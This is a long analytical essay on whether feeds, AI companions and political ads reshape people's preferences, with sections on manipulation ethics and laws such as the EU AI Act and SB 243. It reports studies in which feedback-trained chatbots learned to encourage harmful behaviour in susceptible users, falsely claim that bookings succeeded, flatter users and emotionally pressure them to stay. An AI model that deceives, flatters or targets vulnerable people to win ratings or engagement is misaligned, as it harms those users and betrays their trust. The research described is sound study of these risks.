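| Repeated contact | Shown | Shown for regular users | Shown |
| The person changes | Shown for some opinions, plausible for wants | Shown for attachment | Plausible, but probably a small change |
| The change shapes the next output | Shown on X, through new follows | Plausible | Missing for persuasion |

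Feeds come closest to meeting all five. People who switched on X's algorithm became slightly more conservative on current issues and followed more conservative accounts, whose posts then took up more of their feeds, even in chronological mode. This is the loop running once, but nobody has shown it running again, with the altered feed moving the same people further. The evidence that people change is weaker still for wants such as dieting. The sleep-reminder experiment changed people's feeds and what they watched, but it more likely revealed an existing taste than created a new one.

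For companions, the clearest public account of the first two premises comes from Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company chose the characters' replies. It trained a second model on past chats to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score. In the company's own randomised tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%.

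Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find the replies captivating. That is often true, but companions that plead with users not to leave also lengthen conversations, partly by annoying people. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that what users prefer in the moment is a poor guide to what benefits them over time, though they offer no new data.

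Chai also planned to keep retraining both models on the latest conversations, which would bring it closer to a full loop. But retraining pools everybody's chats, so a change in one user would barely affect the next version. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could respond to one person's changes much faster. The Kirk trial, the best evidence that companions change people, used a chatbot whose warmth the researchers had fixed in advance. The companion column therefore combines findings from different chatbots, and no study has followed all five steps in a single chatbot.

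### Why campaigns seldom close the loop

Because the ballot is secret, a campaign can't see whom its ad persuaded. It could survey voters, but detecting a small effect takes a very large survey. Suppose an ad raises a candidate's support among pensioners from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the campaign would have to survey about 78,000 pensioners, half of them chosen at random to see the ad and the rest not shown it. Even then, it would learn only the average effect, not which pensioners had changed their minds. By the time it had the answer, the election might be over, and the next one would have different candidates and issues.

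Survey experiments with paid participants are easier, but they still need many people. According to MIT News, Tappin and his colleagues needed more than 23,000 participants to learn which ads worked on whom for just two policies.

Political campaigns know who donated and can send those people more appeals for money. Platforms likewise use data on who clicks to decide who sees an ad. Both processes favour people who already agree with the campaign, so a campaign can raise plenty of money without changing anyone's mind.

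A campaign chatbot could get around some of these obstacles by asking a voter's opinion before and after a conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments. They also had a second model choose, from at least 12 draft replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Chai used nearly the same procedure, except that its second model predicted which reply would keep people talking.

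This is a technical link between AI companions and political persuasion, but an opinion given at the end of a chat is only a proxy for a vote, and most of the shift in opinion fades within months.

### Models trained on users' reactions

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions might come to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

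1. The model replied to thousands of users played by another language model.
2. These simulated users gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down.
3. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. In one version of this, 98% of users gave sensible ratings, while the other 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The descriptions of that 2% included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour with them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The same happened when the descriptions distinguished the 2% by something other than gullibility.

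In another setting, a booking tool failed, and users gave low ratings to replies that admitted it. The chatbot began telling users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot started talking people out of their trips instead. Adding safety examples didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

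The experiments by Williams and colleagues are good evidence that training on ratings can unintentionally produce harmful replies aimed at a few people, but much weaker evidence that such replies change what people want. The simulated therapy patients already wanted the drugs, and each conversation consisted of a single exchange. In another setting, undecided users became more likely to try something harmful, such as smoking. But the researchers had arranged for those users to enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, a set-up they call unrealistic. Training became unstable when they tried using longer conversations.

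A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it despite some expert testers' doubts.

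The episode shows that a company can release a worse chatbot because users rate it well. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

Flattery may also lead to more flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Participants also trusted a flattering model more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. If a company trained its next model on such ratings, that model might flatter people even more, but the study didn't test this.

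A later experiment with simulated users suggests that a model can also lower its standards for everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on users' emotional reactions. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame. Other readers had judged half of the posters at fault.

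Before training, the model told 34% of at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by three or four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation, and hardly changed when none of them did. Asking the model to say if the poster was wrong didn't measurably reduce the increase. The figure rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked and 13 points among those who didn't.

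Zhang and colleagues found that training produced this result by making the model approve of people more readily, without making it worse at telling who was at fault. Approval also rose for posters who had done nothing wrong, and the model distinguished them from posters at fault at least as well as before.

When users said during training that they wanted validation, the model behaved more like the one in the therapy experiment. It approved of at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Whether a model targets susceptible users may therefore depend on whether it can identify them. A companion that remembers months of private conversations would have far more information about a user than the opening message of a chat provides, but nobody has run this experiment with real companion users.

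### Is personalisation the common ingredient?

Personalisation is the most obvious feature the three cases may share. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a person's values and weak points could persuade her more effectively and gradually shift what she wants in a profitable direction. It calls this "preference laundering". The paper argues that this could happen but does not test it.

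Tests so far give little support to the idea that AI systems persuade people more effectively when they know more about them. Personal data added 0.43 points to an average shift of 9.4 in the largest persuasion experiments, and a memory of earlier conversations made little difference in the Kirk trial. These studies lasted no more than four weeks, and the models mostly had only a few basic facts about each person, so a year of intimate conversation could still have a larger effect.

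Personal data may add little to the force of any one message, but it matters much more in a feed, where it can determine which subject a person sees every day. TikTok accounts that lingered on mental-health videos were shown about four times as many of them as accounts that skipped them.

Several other ingredients could explain the effects without personal data:

- **What the system shows.** Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings towards the other party within a week by applying the same rule about hostile posts to everybody.
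- **Repetition.** All three cases involve repeated contact, but repetition doesn't guarantee an effect. The people Acronym reached on Facebook saw its ads an average of 754 times, with no measurable effect on overall turnout.
- **Warmth.** A friendlier manner made people more attached to a chatbot in the Kirk trial. It can't explain much about a ranked feed, which has no manner of its own.
- **Amount of information.** AI models lost their lead over coached debaters when researchers held them to human length and speed. This may explain why chatbots persuade, but people don't miss a companion because it gave them 37 facts.

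The remaining possibility is that each system strongly affects a small, vulnerable minority. If 2% of users changed by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. The Facebook experiments of 2020 could detect changes in hostility as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, so they would probably have missed an effect of this size.

If harm is concentrated among a few vulnerable users, that could explain why some people report severe harm while average effects are near zero. Coincidence could also explain it, since some users of any popular app will fall ill whatever the app does. Researchers could test between these explanations by identifying a vulnerable group beforehand, such as people recovering from an eating disorder, and changing the feeds of a randomly chosen half. The trial would need close medical supervision and should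 only remove material that might be harmful.

### An older worry

A sceptic could reply that the three cases share only a public worry that is older than AI. In 1957 the journalist Vance Packard warned in *The Hidden Persuaders* that advertisers were using psychology to influence people without their knowledge. That year, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted he had too little data to support the claim. Cambridge Analytica's sales brochures belong to the same tradition of claims about hidden influence.

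In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) worry about persuasive AI but also point out that persuasion is an ordinary part of business and politics and often fails to have its intended effect. For example, Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded safer food instead.

The sceptic is mostly right about political ads. Experiments have found small effects or none, and campaigns rarely learn whom they persuaded. Rand, who worked on the targeting study, told MIT News that targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control".

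The sceptical view fits feeds and companions less well, because they share a method as well as a reputation. In both, software records how each person responds and uses those records to choose what to show next. A newspaper editor in 1957 knew how many copies had sold, but not how long each reader spent on each story, and couldn't print a different front page for each reader. The age of a worry is also poor evidence against it, since people worried about cigarette advertising long ago and were right to do so.

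### Where the three are merging

Companies are now connecting the three cases, for example by using people's conversations with a chatbot to choose which posts and ads to show them. Meta (2025) announced that it would start doing this in most regions on 16 December 2025. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, politics, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to show people ads. Its announcement doesn't include the same promise for posts and videos. If Mara asks Meta AI how to lose weight, the rule might prevent some diet ads, but Meta could still show her more dieting videos.

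Ads have also moved into chatbots. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* gives the current rules for users:

- Ads can appear on the Free and Go plans, normally below a reply, but not on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to someone under 18.
- If a user has personalised ads switched on, the system can draw on past chats and memories as well as the current conversation. Personalised ads aren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.
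- OpenAI doesn't allow political ads, and its rules exclude ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics.
- Advertisers can't see people's chats or influence ChatGPT's answers.

The business has grown quickly. Search Engine Journal's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* reports that OpenAI announced an expansion to 31 European countries in August 2026 and began rolling out to seven more Asian markets in September. By 21 October, OpenAI said more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

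ChatGPT ads for ordinary products have the feedback that political campaigns lack. OpenAI tells advertisers that it delivers ads according to "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can optimise for an action such as a purchase. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. It is unclear whether this sells much. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports that most campaigns pay for clicks or aim for outcomes, but questions whether the ads give advertisers enough value.

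OpenAI says it runs the ads on separate systems from the chatbot and doesn't optimise for time spent. The separation matters because a chatbot trained to raise sales could steer people through its replies as well as through the ads below them.

Trade reports give some reasons to watch the boundary between ads and answers. AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT's Endless Ad Iterations* reports that the ads lost their shaded background and then their box, which made them look more like ordinary replies. OpenAI maintains that it labels them clearly. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy* reports that the company also deleted a statement that its partnerships don't influence ChatGPT's product results, though OpenAI still says the results aren't ads. Deleting the statement gives OpenAI more freedom, but it doesn't show that any partner has paid for a recommendation.

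Companions have moved onto social platforms. Meta has let Instagram users create AI characters and chat with them since 2024, and in 2025 xAI, which owns X, added animated companions to its Grok app. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* describes a revised policy that covers prompts, replies and user feedback across Meta's generative AI features. The policy presumably covers conversations with AI characters too. If so, a single company could use what people tell a companion to choose which videos and ads to show them.

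Burtell and Woodside imagined a companion that does the advertising itself. A user asks his virtual girlfriend what to have for dinner, and she names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. After a televised debate, she asks what he thought of it and casts doubt on one of the candidates. OpenAI's current rules would forbid both of these hypothetical examples in ChatGPT. A campaign that did this would get a voter's attention and trust, and would learn immediately whether he had changed his mind. Political ads have never given campaigns all three together.

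Meta could already measure what the simpler combination adds. It could stop using AI chats to choose recommendations for a random group of users and, six months later, compare what they and everyone else watch, buy and say they want.

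## When shaping is manipulation

Teachers, friends and parents all shape what people want, so it isn't wrong in itself for a feed, an AI companion or an ad to do the same. Critics who call it manipulation have to identify something wrong with how it does so.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons she can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Much influence is neither, and not all of it is suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which creates an impression but tells the interviewer little about what the candidate is usually like.

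Calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong overall. Few philosophers would condemn an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. People can also be harmed without being manipulated. Mara's dieting videos might make her ill even if they were all honest and she knew exactly why she was getting them.

### Four tests

**Hidden influence.** In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own decision. They argue that people can take influences into account when they know about them. A shopper who notices a countdown clock on a website can decide to ignore it.

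The usual counterexample is a guilt trip. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses Janice, who plans a holiday in New York. Her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt trips are attempts at covert influence that the manipulator failed to hide. But Janice's father hid nothing and got what he wanted, so it is odd to say that he failed to manipulate her.

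**Weakened reasoning.** An influence could also be manipulative because it bypasses or impairs a person's judgement. Taken literally, "bypassing" judgement covers very little beyond subliminal messages as popularly imagined. If it covers every appeal to emotion, it includes graphic smoking warnings, which most people think are fair.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a version between these extremes. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention inappropriate to the situation. Examples are a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, and too much attention to something that matters little. This version is useful for judging feeds because it includes attention, but somebody still has to decide how much attention is too much.

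**Exploited vulnerability.** Some weaknesses are nearly universal, such as reluctance to abandon something after spending hours on it, while others, such as grief, belong to one person at one time. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting ads this way. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) note in *Online Manipulation* that the company did not deny that the information could be used to influence the teenagers.

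It is possible to act on a vulnerability without exploiting it. A charity could use the same signals to show a teenager a helpline number. The test must therefore distinguish between using a weakness against someone and helping them with it.

The remaining test is whether the person would reject the change if she thought about it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, base their account on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish he didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A feed of mushroom recipes that changed his taste would benefit him by giving him a preference he wants.

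People also have preferences about how their tastes change. A man might be happy for a friend to talk him into liking opera, but resent finding out that a company had done it to sell tickets. Ashton and Franklin think a recommender should respect both kinds of preference. They also think that measuring what caused a change can't show whether the person welcomed it.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a feed shows Ines a video of a kingfisher, then hundreds more about birds. A year later she owns a telescope, gets up at five on Saturdays and has never been happier.

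A second user, Daniel, says goodnight to his AI companion, which replies that it will be lonely and begs him to stay. He feels guilty and stays another twenty minutes.

In a third case, a candidate runs an ad about burglary. Every figure in it is correct, but the campaign shows it only to people its software classifies as anxious.

Finally, a widow named Ruth talks to an AI companion every evening. She knows that it is software and that its maker profits when she comes back. She depends on it and is glad that she does.

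| Case | Hidden influence | Weakened reasoning | Exploited vulnerability | Rejected on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and the birds | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Daniel and the plea | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The burglary ad | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Depends on the voter |
| Ruth and her companion | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Whether Ines's feed counts as hidden influence depends on what she has to know about it. She knows that the app recommends videos, but she probably doesn't know that it chose bird videos because people with similar histories watched them for longest. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss this difficulty in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which proposes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the main ingredients of manipulation. A person may be unaware of how a system chooses, how its makers trained it, or even that it is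 operating, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance makes the influence covert. If any of them is enough, nearly every feed is covert, including Ines's.

Susser and colleagues would not excuse hidden influence just because it led a person to something she wanted, since in their view manipulation still harms the way she decides. They ask the reader to imagine that a bad habit she had fought all her life suddenly vanished. She would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had caused the change.

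Daniel's case is hard for anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden, because he can see what the plea is for. Yet it appeals to a guilt that doesn't fit the situation, since there is no good reason to think the software will be lonely. He would probably resent it later, too, since such pleas work partly by annoying people. One could object that the company's reason for the plea is still hidden, but if Daniel read about the company's methods in the newspaper and still felt too guilty to leave, the plea would hardly be more acceptable.

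Carroll and colleagues would classify Daniel's case differently. They suggest that someone who is aware of an influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. But coercion is too strong a word here, because Daniel can close the app and lose only a few minutes of peace of mind.

Researchers who define manipulation as covert often have trouble excluding open pressure. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a definition but counts emotional blackmail, an open tactic, among its 15 manipulative tactics. In the study, 13 language models each held 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played the user. The more emotional blackmail a model used, the less the simulated user resisted (a correlation of −0.81). GPT-4o also did the scoring, so this isn't evidence about people.

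The burglary ad is true, but a true ad can still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about real crashes. A voter who sees only the ad can't tell that the campaign picked her for her anxiety, and she may worry about burglary far more than the figures justify. Susser and colleagues raise a similar objection to a psychiatrist who advertises only to people he suspects are depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. The objection to the burglary ad would mostly disappear if the campaign had shown it to everyone in a district with many burglaries.

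Ruth's case is the best evidence that manipulation and harm are different complaints. If she has stopped answering her sister's calls, her friends could reasonably say that her companion is bad for her. But she knows what the companion is and why it exists. To call her manipulated, a critic would have to show that the companion used her grief to make her dependent, or that her dependence produced her approval.

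Someone who wants a single verdict could follow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence is more clearly manipulative the more typical features it has, such as secrecy, exploiting weaknesses and unwanted effects, but no single feature is essential. On this view, the burglary ad and the plea are fairly clear cases of manipulation, Ruth's case is doubtful and Ines's hardly counts. That seems about right, though it is not much help to a judge, who has to decide where manipulation begins.

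### Influence that nobody intended

Janice's father knew what he was doing, but an AI companion may plead only because training rewarded replies that kept people talking. Perhaps nobody at the company wrote or approved a plea. If manipulation requires an intention, it is unclear whose intention that would be.

Carroll and colleagues separate incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for watch time could gain by steering people into a long series that they finish only because they have already watched half of it. But the system may never learn to do this. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a result if one can understand its behaviour as planning for that result, and add that attributing intent to the system doesn't excuse its designers.

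One of the methods they review suggests a way to test why a companion pleads with users who say goodbye. Engineers could retrain it so that it is no longer rewarded when a user stays after saying goodbye. If the pleading stops, its function was to keep users there. If it continues, the model may be copying the clingy lovers in its training text.

The law can also attribute an intention to people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at what the designers wanted, what the product is for, what the user intended, or what effects anyone could have foreseen. The last test resembles negligence. A company that reads its own research on farewell pleas and keeps the pleas in its product can't easily claim it didn't foresee the result.

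Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows the other person good reasons to do what he wants. This describes an engagement-ranked feed well, because its formula doesn't measure whether users are shown good reasons. But the definition may be too broad. It would also cover a playlist whose songs are chosen by predicted listening time, and few people feel manipulated by a playlist.

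Openness doesn't fully prevent manipulation. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), Klenk argues that revealing what influences an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. A platform could test ten truthful explanations of why a user is seeing a post and display whichever one keeps her scrolling longest.

### When the changed person approves

Ines is glad to be a birdwatcher, but that doesn't settle whether the feed manipulated her, because it helped shape the preferences she now judges by. A recruit who has spent a year in a cult may be just as glad. If approval after the change were enough to rule out manipulation, we would always miss the most thorough manipulation, because it produces that approval too.

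Asking people in advance avoids this problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answers into account. Ashton and Franklin imagine a recommender that warns people how a video might change them and asks for consent, much as film ratings warn of violence. But people can't always judge a taste they don't yet have. Ines, for example, would have said no if asked whether she wanted to spend her Saturdays in a damp wooden hide.

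Asking both before and after works better, because the answers separate the easy cases from the hard ones:

| | Glad afterwards | Sorry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted the change beforehand** | Little to object to | Perhaps an honest mistake |
| **Didn't want it beforehand** | Ines, but also the cult recruit | The clearest complaint |

One could distinguish Ines's case from the recruit's by showing each of them how the change happened. Susser and colleagues observe that people who learn they have been manipulated feel played. If Ines read the record of every video the feed had chosen and why, she probably wouldn't mind and would go back to her telescope. The recruit might be horrified to learn that the group had cut him off from his friends on purpose.

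A user whose preferences were changed by a feed might also say that the change was for his own good. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences, or what they want to want, and then satisfy the new ones without appearing to do anything wrong. They think meta-preferences are harder to shift than ordinary tastes, just as a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch but not whether she wants to be healthy. Nobody knows how well that would hold after years of daily recommendations. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to different feeds, asking them what they want to want, and comparing how the groups' answers had changed a year later.

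No one has a standpoint free of all influence, and none of these replies provides one. Ines judges her feed by standards she got from parents, schools and friends. But if a person would reject a change once she knew how it came about, that is a good reason to object to it. Her approval is better evidence if she knew the facts when she gave it and could easily have stopped.

### Choosing a baseline

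To say that a feed changed someone, one has to say compared with what. Suppose Ines's interest in birds was 20 out of 100 when she joined the app and is 60 a year later. The invented figures below show where it would have been otherwise:

| Compared with | Her interest would be | Effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her interest when she joined | 20 | +40 |
| A feed of random videos | 25 | +35 |
| A chronological feed | 35 | +25 |
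| No app, and a walking club instead | 65 | −5 |

All four comparisons are legitimate, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the feed made her keener. Carroll and colleagues argue that starting preferences are a poor standard because people change anyway, often for the better. Ashton and Franklin criticise the random feed that an earlier simulation used to represent natural change. No one's ordinary life consists of random recommendations, and a change that random videos wouldn't have caused may still be welcome.

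A "natural" change in someone's views, meaning one that would have happened without the feed, is not necessarily good. If a man's friends would have made him more extreme than his feed did, adjusting the feed to match their influence would make him more extreme. Treating every deliberate influence as manipulation would avoid the need to choose a baseline, but it would also classify software that picks exercises to teach children maths as manipulative.

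Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that because a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, putting the salad there can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. On a crowded train where passengers can't help bumping into one another, a man uses the bumping as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He is still to blame for the shove, even though some bumping was inevitable. Every feed has to put something first, but its designers are still responsible for what they chose and why.

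The baseline problem is therefore most serious when measuring how much a feed changed people, and matters less when judging the method of influence. We can see that the chatbot played on Daniel's guilt without knowing how long he would have talked to a different one. For measurement, researchers can report several baselines and trust a conclusion more if it holds under all of them.

### What the laws forbid

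Lawmakers have mostly chosen tests that an inspector can apply from outside, so none of the main laws is based on what a person would endorse on reflection.

| Law | Applies from | Main test | Would it stop Daniel's companion from pleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Weakened reasoning or exploited vulnerability, plus serious harm | Only if serious harm was likely |
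| EU political advertising regulation | October 2025 | Hidden influence | Not covered |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Hidden influence, with extra protection for minors | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Exploited vulnerability | Probably, judging by the draft |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

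These conditions exclude most everyday cases, such as Daniel's loss of twenty minutes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that small losses, such as laundry left undone, can add up to years of mindless scrolling, but a regulator would have to prove that total for a particular system. The word "purposefully" is another obstacle. In a paper on an earlier draft of the law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) read the word as requiring intent, which would exempt systems that manipulate by accident. The final text is somewhat broader because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective.

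The Act's ban on emotion recognition is limited to workplaces and schools, but its ban on manipulation applies everywhere. The Bennett School post on AI companions is therefore only partly right when it argues that the prohibitions concentrate on workplaces and schools and miss intimate relationships. It is right that the Act wasn't written with companions in mind. No regulator had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025, so its effect on companies is hard to judge. The Commission's cases against TikTok rest on the Digital Services Act.

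The EU's regulation on political advertising deals with the burglary ad more directly. Every political ad must carry a label and show who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it. Online targeting with personal data requires the person's explicit and separate consent. Profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as political opinions, ethnicity or health, is illegal even with consent. A list of voters with anxiety disorders would almost certainly count as health data, so a campaign couldn't use it to target even a truthful ad. It is less clear whether a guess that someone is a worrier would also count.

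Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU before the regulation applied, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Their withdrawal removed open, honest ads along with the others, but left ordinary posts by politicians in the feeds. The withdrawal probably changed few votes, judging by the experiments that removed political ads from Americans' feeds in 2020. It may have hurt new candidates more than famous ones, because newcomers have fewer followers to reach for free.

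California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use.

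The law doesn't help Ruth, who already knows she is talking to an AI, and it doesn't stop a companion from begging Daniel to stay. The Bennett School post says disclosure is unlikely to achieve much, and quotes a Reddit user who has no doubt about "the reality of my relationship" with an AI companion. Reminders could also upset users who are attached to a companion. Operators' first annual reports on suicide prevention aren't due until July 2027. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have limited minors' access to companions. He argued that children can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state bans them from using it.

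China comes closest to regulating the relationship itself. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that prohibited emotional manipulation and barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required companion services to offer an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would rule out the plea to Daniel.

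The draft also shows how a protective rule can be intrusive. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if they found signs of addiction. The rule would therefore protect Ruth by requiring a company that might exploit her grief to monitor it. She might reasonably object to this more than to anything her companion has said.
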